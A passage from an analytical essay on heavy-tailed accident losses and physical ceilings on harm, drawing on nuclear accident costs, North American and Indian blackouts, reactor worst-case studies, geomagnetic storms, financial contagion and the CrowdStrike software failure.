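Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

This hardly changes losses far below the ceiling and stretches those near it towards infinity. With H at $10 trillion and L negligible, a loss of $100 billion becomes $100.5 billion, while a loss of $9.9 trillion becomes $46 trillion. Second, fit a generalised Pareto curve to the values of Z above a threshold L*, which gives α and a scale σ. This is legitimate because Z really has no upper bound. Third, reverse the transformation to get the average loss above the threshold, which Taleb and Cirillo call the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data:

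E[Y | Y > L*] = L* + (H − L*) e^k k^α Γ(1 − α, k), where k = ασ/H

Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which any statistics package can calculate. The result is finite even when α is below 1.

The method takes the ceiling H as given and cannot estimate it. When α is below 1, the shadow mean grows roughly as H^(1−α), so a tenfold error in H at α = 0.55 changes the shadow mean by a factor of about 2.8. More data from far below the ceiling would not reduce that error. Taleb and Cirillo suggest natural ceilings such as a firm's total value or the world's population, but some of these are so high that they rule out very little.

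An upper bound chosen by judgement can also be too low. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, studied blackouts at five US electricity utilities and assumed, as a rough estimate, that the worst possible one would cut off every customer for a month. But by April 2018, Hurricane Maria had already cut off power in Puerto Rico for an average of about three months per connection.

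### Nuclear accidents

Wheatley and colleagues counted as an accident any unintended event at a nuclear facility that killed somebody or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They fitted the tail to the 59 accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million. The estimate of α stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 as they raised the threshold from $20 million to $1 billion, as it would for a true power law. Klar (2023), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, used a different method on a list of 216 nuclear incidents and found less stability. Klar concluded that an exponent around 0.65 was possible and that an infinite mean was very likely.

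Errors in individual costs affect the exponent much less than the record cost. A later revision raised Chernobyl's cost from $32 billion to $259 billion, making it the costliest accident in place of Fukushima. That revision would lower the Hill estimate of α only from 0.55 to about 0.54, because it changes just one of the 59 logarithms used in the estimate.

Luck could explain why past nuclear accidents were survivable, so the absence of a ruinous one is almost no evidence that losses have a limit. If there were no limit and α = 0.55, an accident costing more than $20 million would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of costing at least $100 trillion, about a year's world output. There would be a 99% chance of seeing no such loss in 59 accidents. A limit far above the largest loss so far would be just as hard to detect. If it were $16.6 trillion, a hundred times the cost of Fukushima, the largest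 loss in 59 accidents would typically be about $60 billion, less than half a percent of the limit.

Wheatley and colleagues also calculated the average cost of an accident for different ceilings. About one accident above $20 million happens each year, so the average cost per accident is also roughly the expected loss per year. For a power law cut off at H, the mean is

E[X] = α/(1 − α) × (H^(1−α) − u^(1−α)) / (u^(−α) − H^(−α))

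With α = 0.55 and u = $20 million, this formula gives the second column below. The third column uses the shadow mean with the same α and threshold. Its first row is blank because that method needs a ceiling well above the largest loss.

| Assumed ceiling | Mean with a sharp cut-off | Shadow mean |
|---|---|---|
| $166 billion (Fukushima) | $1.4 billion | – |
| $1.66 trillion | $4.0 billion | $6.4 billion |
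| $16.6 trillion | $11.3 billion | $18.1 billion |

Wheatley and colleagues' table evidently swaps the labels of two models. It lists mean losses of $1.5 billion, $5.4 billion and $20.5 billion for the plain power law, and assigns the figures in the second column to a model with a heavier upper tail. In the heavier-tailed model, α falls to 0.4 above $1.1 billion. If 5 of the 59 accidents lie above that threshold, as the fit implies, this model's means exactly match the figures printed for the plain power law. The error makes little difference if Fukushima is the worst case, but it nearly doubles the expected loss at the highest ceiling.

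Taleb and Cirillo write that a sharp cut-off gives a higher mean than their method, a smooth transformation. But with the same α, their formula shows that the sharp cut-off gives a lower mean whenever α is below 1 and the ceiling, H, is very high. This is because a sharp cut-off spreads the probability of losses above H over all the smaller losses, while the smooth transformation puts it just below H.

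The heavier model is based on a suspicion that the largest accidents are "dragon-kings", Didier Sornette's term for extreme events that follow a different distribution from smaller ones because some extra mechanism amplifies them. The best evidence comes from radiation releases. Wheatley and colleagues used a magnitude scale, M = log₁₀(20R), where R is the radioactivity released in terabecquerels. Most accidents followed a power law in R, but Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, a Soviet accident of 1957, clustered between 7 and 8, well above the fitted line. A model with a separate group for the largest accidents fitted significantly better (p = 0.04).

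That is suggestive, but the test rests on only 15 accidents. Three Mile Island is also an odd member of the group. It scores higher than Fukushima, but *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2013) leaves it out of its count of large releases because little radioactive gas or iodine escaped. For costs, the corresponding test gave p-values of around 0.1.

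A real cluster among the largest accidents could mean that accidents escalate uncontrollably past a certain point, in which case a power law fitted to smaller accidents understates the danger. It could also result from a ceiling on harm, if badly damaged reactors tend to release a similar share of a similar stock of radioactive material. Accident costs have not clustered this way so far.

The losses may also not follow a power law at all. When Wheatley and colleagues included accidents from before 1980, a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed, fitted better than a single power law. Its tail gets steeper as losses grow, so its mean is finite. Even so, their log-normal fit gives a 42% chance that an accident costlier than Fukushima would cost at least twice as much, and about a 5% chance that it would cost ten times as much. The choice of curve greatly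 affects estimates for the far tail, but under either curve it would be a mistake to treat the largest loss so far as the worst case.

### Blackouts

North American utilities have to report large blackouts, and several teams have analysed the records for 1984 to 2006. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) measures size by the power lost and estimates α at 0.98 for the western grid, 0.82 for the eastern grid, though the eastern fit was poor, and 1.16 for all of North America. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar) adjusts earlier blackouts for growth in demand and estimates α at 1.2.

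Hines and colleagues used this to calculate a "100-year blackout", the size that has a 1% chance of being reached in any one year. With 5.3 blackouts a year above 1,000 megawatts, the condition is approximately

5.3 × (S/1,000)^(−1.2) = 0.01

which gives S = 186,000 megawatts, about three times the 2003 blackout and over a quarter of peak demand in the continental United States in 2000. At α = 1.15 the answer rises to 233,000 megawatts, and at Clauset's 1.3 it falls to about 124,000. The whole western grid carries only about 150,000 megawatts, so a blackout of 186,000 would have to happen in the larger eastern grid or spread between grids. The formula takes no account of such boundaries.

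The fits also give some reason to doubt the power law. As Hines and colleagues raised the threshold from 300 to 500 and then to about 1,000 megawatts, their estimate of α rose from 0.90 to 0.97 and then to 1.19. Under a true power law it would have stayed roughly the same. A rising exponent means the curve bends downwards, as a log-normal does. Zaretzki, Briggs and colleagues (2009), in *Distributions of large-scale power outages*, studied US outages over the same years and found them much closer to a log-normal distribution than to a power law. Hines and colleagues had compared the power law only with a Weibull distribution, which has a thinner tail. The power law fitted better, but above the highest threshold their test did not reject the Weibull either (p = 0.19).

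These records contain no blackout of a whole interconnection (the North American term for a synchronous area), so they can't show how likely one is. Carreras and colleagues point out that such a blackout may be merely rare or may be extremely unlikely. When they added one hypothetical blackout of the entire western grid to 22 years of data, the estimated risk from large blackouts (probability times cost) rose almost fivefold.

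A theory of why blackout sizes follow a power law might help where data are lacking. Carreras and colleagues favour self-organised criticality, in which growing demand pushes a grid closer to its limits until lines start to fail. After a large blackout, engineers strengthen the weak parts, and the grid becomes safer until demand catches up. These opposing pressures keep the grid near a critical point at which one failure triggers, on average, about one more. Near that point, the sizes of cascades follow a power law up to the size of the grid. The theory also predicts that blackouts influence later ones over long periods. Carreras and colleagues found mild evidence of this in the east and weaker, inconclusive evidence in the west.

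Tommaso Nesti, Fiona Sloothaak and Bert Zwart (2020) proposed a simpler explanation, that the distribution of blackout sizes comes from the distribution of city sizes. In their model, a cascade splits the grid into disconnected islands, and the largest blackouts happen when an island containing a big city has too little power. The number of people affected is then roughly proportional to the city's population. Clauset's estimates fit this explanation, with α at 1.37 for US cities and 1.3 for blackouts. But the match depends on which estimates one uses. Chen and Wang cite an exponent close to 1 for city sizes, and other fits to North American blackouts range from about 0.8 to 1.2.

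The two theories imply different worst cases. If city sizes cause the power law, it should weaken beyond the size of the largest city, because a bigger blackout would need several cities to fail together. If self-organised criticality causes it, the power law could extend to blackouts of the whole grid. The 2012 blackout in India covered an area with 620 million people, many times the population of any city, so the size of a blackout cannot depend only on city sizes.

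Smaller, local grids have heavy tails too. Ahmad and Dobson measured blackouts at their five utilities by minutes without power per customer and found α between 0.71 and 1.44, with the highest value at a mainly urban utility. Their earlier paper, *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025), gives almost the same range for costs, but it assumes cost is proportional to customer-hours lost, so it adds little independent evidence. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) reports a similar tail in the number of separate outages per event.

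The worst blackout at the first utility in Ahmad and Dobson's data caused 820 minutes of lost power per customer, about a fiftieth of the assumed one-month ceiling. They think the data probably don't yet include the largest possible blackout. They also show that a plain average of past blackouts would be unreliable. If two years of records are enough to estimate their logarithmic index, estimating the average with comparable accuracy would take at least 200 years of records at most of the utilities.

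### Computer networks and finance

Evidence on networks and finance is less direct. Chen and Wang collected exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber risks and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, which come from causes such as fraud, errors and failed systems. Both categories include deliberate acts as well as accidents. They also describe losses to single firms, so the largest possible loss is much smaller than the cost of a crisis.

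Returns on shares and other assets have thinner tails, with a finite mean and exponents of perhaps 3 to 5. At α = 4, a new record one-day fall would have only a 6% chance of being at least double the old record. But one-day falls are little help in estimating how bad the worst financial crisis could be. The Great Depression was a long series of losses and bank failures, each of which made the next more likely, and there have been too few crises on that scale to fit a curve to them.

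The following table compares the estimates, assuming in each case that the power law continues beyond the record.

| Accidents and measure | Source | α | New record at least double | New record at least ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, cost | Wheatley and colleagues | 0.55 | 68% | 28% |
| Western grid, power lost | Carreras and colleagues | 0.98 | 51% | 10% |
| North America, power lost | Hines and colleagues | 1.2 | 44% | 6% |
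| Five US utilities, minutes per customer | Ahmad and Dobson | 0.71–1.44 | 37–61% | 4–19% |
| Cyber risks, cost to firms | Chen and Wang | 0.6–0.7 | 62–66% | 20–25% |

### Small errors about cascades

Engineers usually estimate nuclear risk by listing the ways a plant could fail, assigning a probability to each step, and multiplying. Sornette and colleagues compared these estimates with history. The more pessimistic ones put core damage at about one case per 10,000 reactor-years, so the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years up to 2011 should have produced about one case. There were three to five, depending on how one counts Fukushima's three damaged reactors. For accidents costing more than $1 billion, the predicted frequency was too low by a factor of about 100.

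Their explanation is a simple model of a cascade. An accident starts with damage S₀. At each stage it continues with probability β, and each new stage does Λ times as much damage as the one before. The chance of reaching stage n is βⁿ. If Λ is above 1, the latest stages dominate the total, so the damage s is roughly proportional to Λⁿ. Solving for n and substituting gives

P(damage > s) ∝ s^(−α), where α = |ln β| / ln Λ

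A power law arises whenever damage grows from stage to stage, even without a freak event. If Λ, the ratio of each stage's damage to that of the stage before, is below 1, the total damage has an upper bound. At Λ = 0.9, for example, the later stages together do at most nine times the initial damage.

Sornette and colleagues fitted the model to a safety analysis from the 1970s and got β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05. For the actual history of 99 accidents they got β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10. The formula turns these into very different exponents:

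- safety analysis: 0.105 / 0.049 = 2.2
- actual accidents: 0.051 / 0.095 = 0.54

Both parameters differ by only about 5%, but the mean and variance are finite under the first exponent and infinite under the second. The chance that a new record is at least ten times the old one rises from under 1% to 29%. An error in only one parameter would lower α to between 1.0 and 1.1, so both errors are needed to bring it clearly below 1.

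The model describes a reactor accident only loosely. It takes nearly 80 stages to get from $10 million of damage to the cost of Fukushima, and no plant has 80 barriers that fail in turn. A direct fit to the same 99 accidents gives α = 0.7 rather than 0.54. Sornette and colleagues also caution that the data are not reliable enough to base policy on. The model's sensitivity to the probability that an accident continues at each stage is the more useful result, and it follows from the formula whatever the data. When that probability is close to 1, a small error in it can cause a large error in estimates of the largest accidents.

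### Whether systems change too much for statistics

All these fits assume that future accidents will resemble past ones, but engineers change their systems after each disaster. The 1957 Windscale fire in Britain led reactor designers to adopt several barriers against a release of radioactive material. Three Mile Island led to full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency instructions, and Fukushima led to designs that can cool a reactor for long periods without mains power. Some nuclear experts conclude that no one can determine the risk from past accidents, because each happened in a plant unlike the ones before it.

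Wheatley and colleagues reply that drivers and firms also learn from accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in their losses. Researchers can also check whether the pattern has changed. Sornette and colleagues found that nuclear incidents became roughly 70% less frequent after Chernobyl, but that the proportion of severe ones did not detectably fall. In the larger data set, the median cost of an accident fell from $283 million to $77 million after Three Mile Island, while the tail became heavier. Hines and colleagues found no decline in the frequency of large blackouts between 1984 and 2006.

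This is a good answer to the claim that statistics are useless, but it does not show that the tail stays fixed. Sornette and colleagues compared groups of 25 accidents. In groups that small, the standard error of an exponent near 0.7 is about 0.14, so a change from 0.7 to 0.9 could easily go unnoticed. A safeguard that works only in the most severe accidents would not show up in the data until several such accidents had happened. The blackout records in these studies are also twenty years old.

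Near misses provide more data than the few disasters on record. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) used a much larger database of events that could have led to an accident. It again found a power law with a separate group of extreme cases, and attributed 95% of the risk to external factors. It calculated that new designs focused on those factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one per 300 years of operating the world's reactors, compared with the one every 75 to 185 years implied by the 2015 models. Making such accidents rarer would not lower the upper bound on harm unless the designs also reduced how much radioactive material a reactor could release or how much that release could affect.

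## Physical limits on what can fail or be released

Physical limits cap the size of an accident either because the system holds only so much material or energy or because a disturbance can spread only through connected equipment. These limits are dependable, since they hold even when people make mistakes. But a limit must be fairly close to the size of the worst recorded accident to help explain why past accidents were survivable. Some limits have also risen as reactors grew and grids merged.

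### Early estimates of the worst reactor accident

A power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because only 3% to 5% of its uranium is the type that weapons require, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The danger comes from radioactive fragments, called fission products, that build up in the fuel as uranium atoms split. They can escape in large amounts only if the fuel melts. The fuel can melt even after the reactor shuts down, because the fission products keep giving off heat, at first several percent of what the reactor produced at full power.

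A reactor's stock of short-lived fission products is roughly proportional to its power. That stock sets a firm limit on how much one reactor can release, but the limit is higher for more powerful reactors.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, published its first worst-case estimate for a reactor accident in 1957, in *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). The report considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. In its worst case, the cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment building all failed, and half of the fission products escaped. Such an accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Experts polled by the AEC put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but the AEC conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

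In the same year, the Windscale fire in Britain released about 20,000 curies of radioactive iodine, which Bodanski (2004) links to an estimated 13 deaths from thyroid cancer. Chernobyl later released more than 2,000 times as much iodine, so a planner in 1957 who treated the worst accident on record as the worst possible would have greatly underestimated the danger. WASH-740 avoided this error because it started from what a reactor contains.

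Congress asked for an update in 1964. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the new results were worse simply because reactors had become larger and held more fission products. The campaign group WISE International puts the new worst case at up to 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the update, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, obtained it through a freedom of information request in 1973.

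The AEC had hoped to show that such an accident was extremely improbable. One contractor could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, ranged from once in 100 million years to once in 10 million billion years. The highest and lowest frequencies across the two estimates differed by a factor of about twenty trillion, and the AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless.

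### How containment stopped being a strict limit

Until the mid-1960s, American regulators counted on the containment building to hold everything in, whatever happened to the fuel. In 1966, while they were reviewing plans for large reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, their expert advisers realised that a melted core might burn through the steel reactor vessel and then breach the containment. The risk came from the reactors' size, because a larger core gives off more heat but the surfaces through which heat can escape do not grow in proportion.

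Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later described how this changed the case for nuclear power. Before 1966, he said, the consequence of even the worst accident "was zero". Afterwards safety became "'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic,'" and the industry had to admit that a severe accident was possible and argue that it was very unlikely.

General Electric, which built reactors, wanted to rely on emergency cooling with so many backups that a meltdown would not be credible. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, objected that this undervalued independent defences that work in different ways. The AEC kept the containment requirement but weakened it. According to Wellock, a 1965 draft of its design rules required the containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin".

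Regulators then depended on probabilities that nobody could check. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Backups multiply safety only if they fail independently, and General Electric's figure could be right only if their failures were almost perfectly independent. At a West German reactor, however, a shared manufacturing defect had already disabled the relays that were supposed to trigger a shutdown.

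### WASH-1400, CRAC-2 and SOARCA

The *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, was the first attempt to calculate the probabilities and consequences of a full range of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led about 60 people for three years. They used data on pumps, valves and operators to calculate the probabilities of chains of failures, and paired the results with local weather and population, which gave 140,000 combinations.

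The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years and that most meltdowns would kill nobody. The containment would eventually fail, but it would usually hold long enough for much of the radioactive material to settle on surfaces inside. If the molten core then melted through the floor, the soil would trap most of the remaining material.

The largest accident in the study had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. It was projected to cause 3,300 early deaths, about 45,000 later deaths from cancer and $14 billion of damage, and to force people to leave 290 square miles. *All About Meltdowns*, by the Canadian campaign group CCNR, also lists 45,000 cases of radiation sickness.

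These figures are where the calculation stopped, and actual accidents have exceeded some of them. The evacuation orders around Fukushima covered more than 400 square miles, and the accident cost more than the $14 billion figure, even after adjusting that figure for inflation to about $85 billion today. The comparison is a little unfair because three reactors melted down at Fukushima, while WASH-1400 considered one at a time. Still, if the estimate was right, an accident that large should have been extremely unlikely.

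Meltdowns have also been more frequent than the study predicted, and Sornette and colleagues found that such estimates are generally too low. In *Assessing the risks of nuclear accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque count 12 meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years, or about one per 1,200, though some were very limited. They point out that such predictions cover only known causes and assume that operators follow every safety rule.

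In 1982 Sandia National Laboratories used a computer model called CRAC-2 to estimate the worst results of an accident at each American plant. The figures CCNR reproduces include 1,190 early deaths for one reactor in Arkansas and 19,000 for one at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. The two reactors were almost the same size, so the difference comes from their surroundings. The highest estimate was about 100,000 early deaths, at Salem in New Jersey. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000) warned that an American reactor accident could kill more people than the Nagasaki bomb, and the Salem estimate is higher than that bomb's death toll.

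These peaks occur only if the largest release in the model drifts towards a populated area and rain washes it out of the air there before people leave. That combination is unlikely, so the peaks are poor forecasts, but they are closer to an upper bound than WASH-1400's overall result.

In 2007 the NRC began SOARCA, a set of studies that used better models of how fuel melts and how radioactive material moves. NRC's *Backgrounder on Computer Modeling of Severe Accidents* reports that accidents develop much more slowly and release much less radioactive material than some earlier studies assumed, so the ones analysed would cause "essentially zero immediate deaths".

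| Study | Year | Most early deaths | Most property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740 | 1957 | 3,400 | $7 billion |
| Unpublished update | 1965 | Up to 45,000 (all deaths) | Higher than WASH-740 |
| WASH-1400 | 1975 | 3,300 | $14 billion |
| CRAC-2 | 1982 | About 100,000 | More than $300 billion |
| SOARCA | 2012 | Essentially none | Not a main result |

SOARCA estimated thousands of times less harm than CRAC-2 because it modelled smaller releases and slower accidents, not because the reactors had become that much safer. In CRAC-2's largest release, about two-thirds of the core's caesium escaped. In SOARCA's main cases, usually a few percent at most escaped, because most of the caesium stayed in water or stuck to surfaces inside the plant. The slower accidents also gave people time to leave, and the model assumed that nearly everyone close to the plant did.

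SOARCA is probably the better guide to a typical severe accident. But it analyzed only a handful of scenarios, such as an earthquake that cuts off all electricity, and did not look for the worst possible one. Its results therefore lower the estimate of expected harm from a meltdown but not the upper bound.

### How close Chernobyl and Fukushima came to the ceiling

Chernobyl released 50% to 60% of the iodine-131 in its core and 20% to 40% of the caesium-137, according to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. An explosion had torn the reactor open, its graphite burned for days, and it had no full containment building. The three damaged reactors at Fukushima released about 2% to 8% of their iodine and 1% to 3% of their caesium, according to the UN's scientific committee on radiation, and most of the release fell on the sea.

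By this measure Chernobyl came fairly close to the ceiling. The same reactor could have released at most about twice as much iodine and five times as much caesium. This allows a rough estimate of the worst toll. Fairlie and Sumner's collective dose for Chernobyl was 600,000 person-sieverts. Five times that is 3 million, which at the usual 5% risk per sievert gives

3,000,000 × 0.05 = 150,000 deaths from cancer

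spread over many decades. The estimate assumes the same weather and the same population, and that less volatile materials such as plutonium stayed mostly in the fuel, as they did in 1986. To kill a million people, the release would have to give about seven times as large a collective dose, for instance by drifting over much more crowded country.

But a nuclear site can hold far more fuel than one reactor core. Operators keep used fuel in pools of water, often beside the reactor. The iodine-131 in this fuel decays within months, but caesium-137 has a half-life of thirty years, so it builds up as operators add more fuel. A crowded pool can hold several times as much caesium as the reactor. The pools at La Hague, a French reprocessing plant, hold about 10,000 tonnes of used fuel, roughly the weight of a hundred cores.

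Older fuel gives off little heat and is hard to set alight, so a release of everything in a large pool is much less plausible than a meltdown. An NRC study of a severe earthquake at one American plant estimated the chance of a release from the pool at about one in 10 million years. Except in the weeks after fuel arrived from the reactor, staff would have several days to restore cooling. But the study found that if they failed to do so, a fire in a densely packed pool could displace roughly 4 million people.

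Japan's government had to consider such a case in March 2011, when Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, head of the country's atomic energy commission, to work out how bad the Fukushima accident could become. In Kondo's scenario, another explosion would force workers to leave the plant. Nobody could then pump water into the other reactors and pools, and the used fuel would overheat as well. The government might have to move everyone within 170 kilometres and help people within 250 kilometres, including those in Tokyo, to leave. Kan later estimated that 50 million people lived in the larger area. The actual accident displaced about 150,000.

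The workers stayed, and the fuel stayed covered in the pool that worried planners most, partly because of an unplanned leak of water from a flooded compartment next door. The difference between 150,000 and 50 million people was therefore partly due to courage and luck, and the site held enough radioactive material for the larger accident.

### Why a cascade stops at direct-current links

The generators in a synchronous area run in step, at 50 or 60 cycles a second. If a power station fails, the frequency falls across the whole area. If a line fails, its power shifts at once to other lines, in amounts that depend on their electrical properties rather than on operators' instructions. Those lines may then overload, or the generators at either end may fall out of step, and the disturbance spreads.

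A direct-current link between two grids converts alternating current to direct current at one end and back again at the other, and a control system sets the flow. The two grids can run at different frequencies. If one collapses, the other loses whatever it was importing, but no sudden surge of power crosses the link to fill the gap.

India showed both effects in July 2012. Four of its five regional grids formed one synchronous area, and only direct-current links connected them to the southern grid. Low rainfall in the north had increased demand, many lines were out of service, and a single 400-kilovolt circuit between Bina and Gwalior carried much of the power from west to north. CAG's *Report No. 18 of 2014* (2014), a review by India's state auditor, records a near miss on 29 July, but no one relieved the strain in time.

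At 2:33 the next morning, a protective relay disconnected the Bina–Gwalior line. The government's Enquiry Committee (2012) found that the line had no fault and was not overheating. The relay worked by dividing voltage by current to get impedance. A short circuit makes the current high and the voltage low, so a low impedance normally means that something is wrong. For a line at voltage V carrying power P, the impedance is roughly

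Z = V²/P

The line was carrying 1,450 megawatts and its voltage had sagged to 374 kilovolts, which gives an impedance of about 96 ohms. The impedance would have been about 230 ohms at 400 kilovolts and 691 megawatts, the load at which such a line holds its voltage steady without outside support. Heavy demand had made a healthy line look faulty to the relay. Lai, Zhang and colleagues also concluded in *Lessons Learned from July 2012 Indian Blackout* that the relay had acted when there was no fault on the line.

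The power then took a long route from west to north through the east. The northern generators began to slow relative to the others, more relays opened, and within four seconds the north was isolated, having lost about 5,800 megawatts of imports. Automatic equipment could in theory have disconnected up to 10,000 megawatts of demand to restore the balance, but it disconnected far too little, and the northern grid collapsed.

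The same line tripped again at 1 p.m. on 31 July. This time the grid split inside the eastern region, which left the west separate and intact. The north, east and north-east stayed connected for about a minute, at a dangerously low but steady frequency, and then collapsed. The grid operator's *Report on the Grid Disturbances on 30th July and 31st July 2012* (2012) estimates the lost demand at about 48,000 megawatts, two-thirds of the load in the synchronous area.

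The western grid stayed up because relays happened to cut it off, and the southern grid stayed up because it had never been synchronised with the rest, as Narayan (2012) noted in *A Worrisome Blackout in India*. The south still lost 2,000 megawatts of imports, and its frequency fell from 50.06 to 48.88 hertz. According to the Enquiry Committee, automatic equipment cut off 984 megawatts of southern demand, while a link from the west increased its supply from 880 to 1,100 megawatts. The southern grid then helped to restart the grids that had failed.

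### How joining India's grids raised the ceiling

India gave up this separation seventeen months later, when a new line synchronised the south with the rest of the country on 31 December 2013, according to the power minister's statement in the Lok Sabha's *Linking of Southern Grid with National Grid* (2015). A second circuit followed on 30 June 2014. The minister was answering a member who had asked whether the government would link the southern grid to control blackouts.

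That hope was reasonable because a larger grid has more spinning generators to resist sudden changes in frequency and more reserves to share, so losing one power station matters less. But a disturbance too large for the combined grid can now reach all of it. In 2012 the old synchronous area supplied 75,000 to 80,000 megawatts and the south about 30,000, so the connection increased the size of the largest possible blackout by roughly 40%.

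Growth in demand has raised the upper bound much further. India's demand reached 270,800 megawatts in May 2026, about twice the peak of 2013–14, according to IANS's *Power demand doubles in a decade in India* (2026). A complete grid collapse at that moment would have cut off more than five times as much power as the blackout of 31 July 2012 and affected around 1.45 billion people, compared with 620 million in 2012.

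A synchronous area can fail almost completely, as Pakistan's did in January 2023, but large ones have often split apart before the whole area could fail, as India's did in 2012. When Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025, the alternating-current lines to France disconnected within seconds, and the rest of continental Europe kept its electricity. The continental European synchronous area serves more than 400 million people. It grew when Ukraine and Moldova joined in 2022 and again when the Baltic states joined in 2025.

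Oceans limit how far a cascading blackout can spread. A long undersea cable carrying alternating current uses up its capacity charging and discharging itself, so engineers use direct current for long crossings, which does not synchronize the grids it connects. A cascade that needs a shared frequency therefore could not black out every continent. Even India's grid serves less than a fifth of the world's population.

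### Why relays spread blackouts but protect equipment

The relays that spread the Indian blackout also shortened it by protecting equipment from damage. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, it keeps the line from melting or sagging into a tree but shifts the load onto neighbouring lines. Power stations also disconnect when the grid's frequency falls very low, because the vibration can damage their turbines. A huge grid can therefore lose all power with almost no damage. India restored supply fully by about 9:30 p.m. on 31 July, less than nine hours after the collapse.

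Engineers could set relays to wait longer before disconnecting equipment. Some cascades would then stop early, but others would burn out lines and transformers that take months to replace. The current settings make a wide blackout more likely but a long one less likely.

Relays cannot stop storms and earthquakes from physically damaging equipment. Hurricane Maria brought down lines and towers whether or not they carried current, and earthquakes and ice storms can do the same. This damage is limited to the area the storm or earthquake hits.

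A geomagnetic storm could reach much further. The sun sometimes throws out a cloud of magnetised gas that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives slowly varying currents through long power lines. These currents magnetise the iron cores of transformers beyond their designed range. The transformers heat up and draw so much reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing work) that the grid's voltage can collapse. Direct-current links do not confine the storm's effects, because it acts on all the lines at once.

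In March 1989 a geomagnetic storm blacked out Quebec in about 90 seconds and left 6 million people without power, most of them for around nine hours. It also ruined a large transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Stronger storms struck in 1859 and 1921, before large grids existed.

Experts disagree about what a severe geomagnetic storm would do today. John Kappenman, a consultant, estimated that a repeat of the 1921 storm could put more than 300 large American transformers at risk and cut off power to 130 million people. A 2008 workshop report from the US National Research Council cited a cost of $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year and a recovery of four to ten years. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, concluded in 2012 that voltage collapse was more likely than widespread transformer damage. The blackout would then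 stop the current and save most of the transformers.

Experience so far supports the milder view. Quebec's grid came back within hours, and the strong storms of 2003 and May 2024 destroyed far fewer transformers than Kappenman feared. But none of these storms was as strong as the one in 1859, and the transformer failures of 1989 and 2003 show that a grid does not always collapse soon enough to save its transformers. A geomagnetic storm is therefore one of the few accidents that could cause a blackout as wide as India's and as long as Puerto Rico's.

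### Markets and computer networks

No physical stock limits financial losses in the way that a reactor's fuel limits how much radioactive material it can release. Suppose a bond is worth $100 million, and ten firms each sell insurance on its full value to a different buyer that does not own it. If the borrower defaults and the bond loses 60% of its value, the owner loses $60 million and the ten sellers owe another $600 million in total. The face value of over-the-counter derivatives, which are private contracts of this general kind, passed $800 trillion in 2025, about seven times the world's annual output.

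That number is far larger than what anyone could lose. The buyers in the example gain what the sellers pay, so total wealth falls by only $60 million. Most derivatives also pay out a small part of their face value. The harm comes when sellers cannot pay. A bank with $1 of its own money for every $30 of assets becomes insolvent if those assets lose 3.4% of their value. If it then sells assets in a hurry, prices fall further and other banks fail too. The size of the original loss does not limit the damage to lending, jobs and output.

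The only remaining upper bound is the loss of everything there is to lose. A complete halt in production would reduce annual output by about four times as much as the Great Depression did in the United States, and about seven times as much as it did worldwide. Nothing physical prevented a deeper fall in the Depression. The factories and farms that stood idle in 1933 were intact, so people could resume production without rebuilding first, as they would have to after an earthquake or a war.

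A faulty software update can spread to every computer that accepts it, almost regardless of distance. The 8.5 million computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike accident were less than 1% of those running Windows, by Microsoft's count. An equally bad fault in Windows itself could in principle reach more than a hundred times as many. Software companies usually prevent this by sending an update to a small group of users first, but that precaution is not a physical limit.

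### How far the ceilings are above the records

The table compares records with physical ceilings. The second row instead uses the planners' worst case for Fukushima, because no one has calculated a strict ceiling for displacement.

| Accident and measure | Record | Ceiling or worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor, share of caesium-137 released | 20–40% (Chernobyl) | 100% | 2.5–5 |
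| Nuclear site, people displaced | About 350,000 (Chernobyl) | 50 million | About 140 |
| Indian grid, power lost | 48,000 MW | 270,800 MW | 5.6 |
| Indian grid, people affected | 620 million | 1.45 billion | 2.3 |
| Windows software, computers disabled | 8.5 million | More than 1 billion | More than 100 |
| Finance, fall in annual world output | About 15% | 100% | About 7 |

The smaller ratios are only partly reassuring, because each ceiling applies to only one measure of harm. A blackout of all India would affect only 2.3 times as many people as the record blackout, but it could last far longer.

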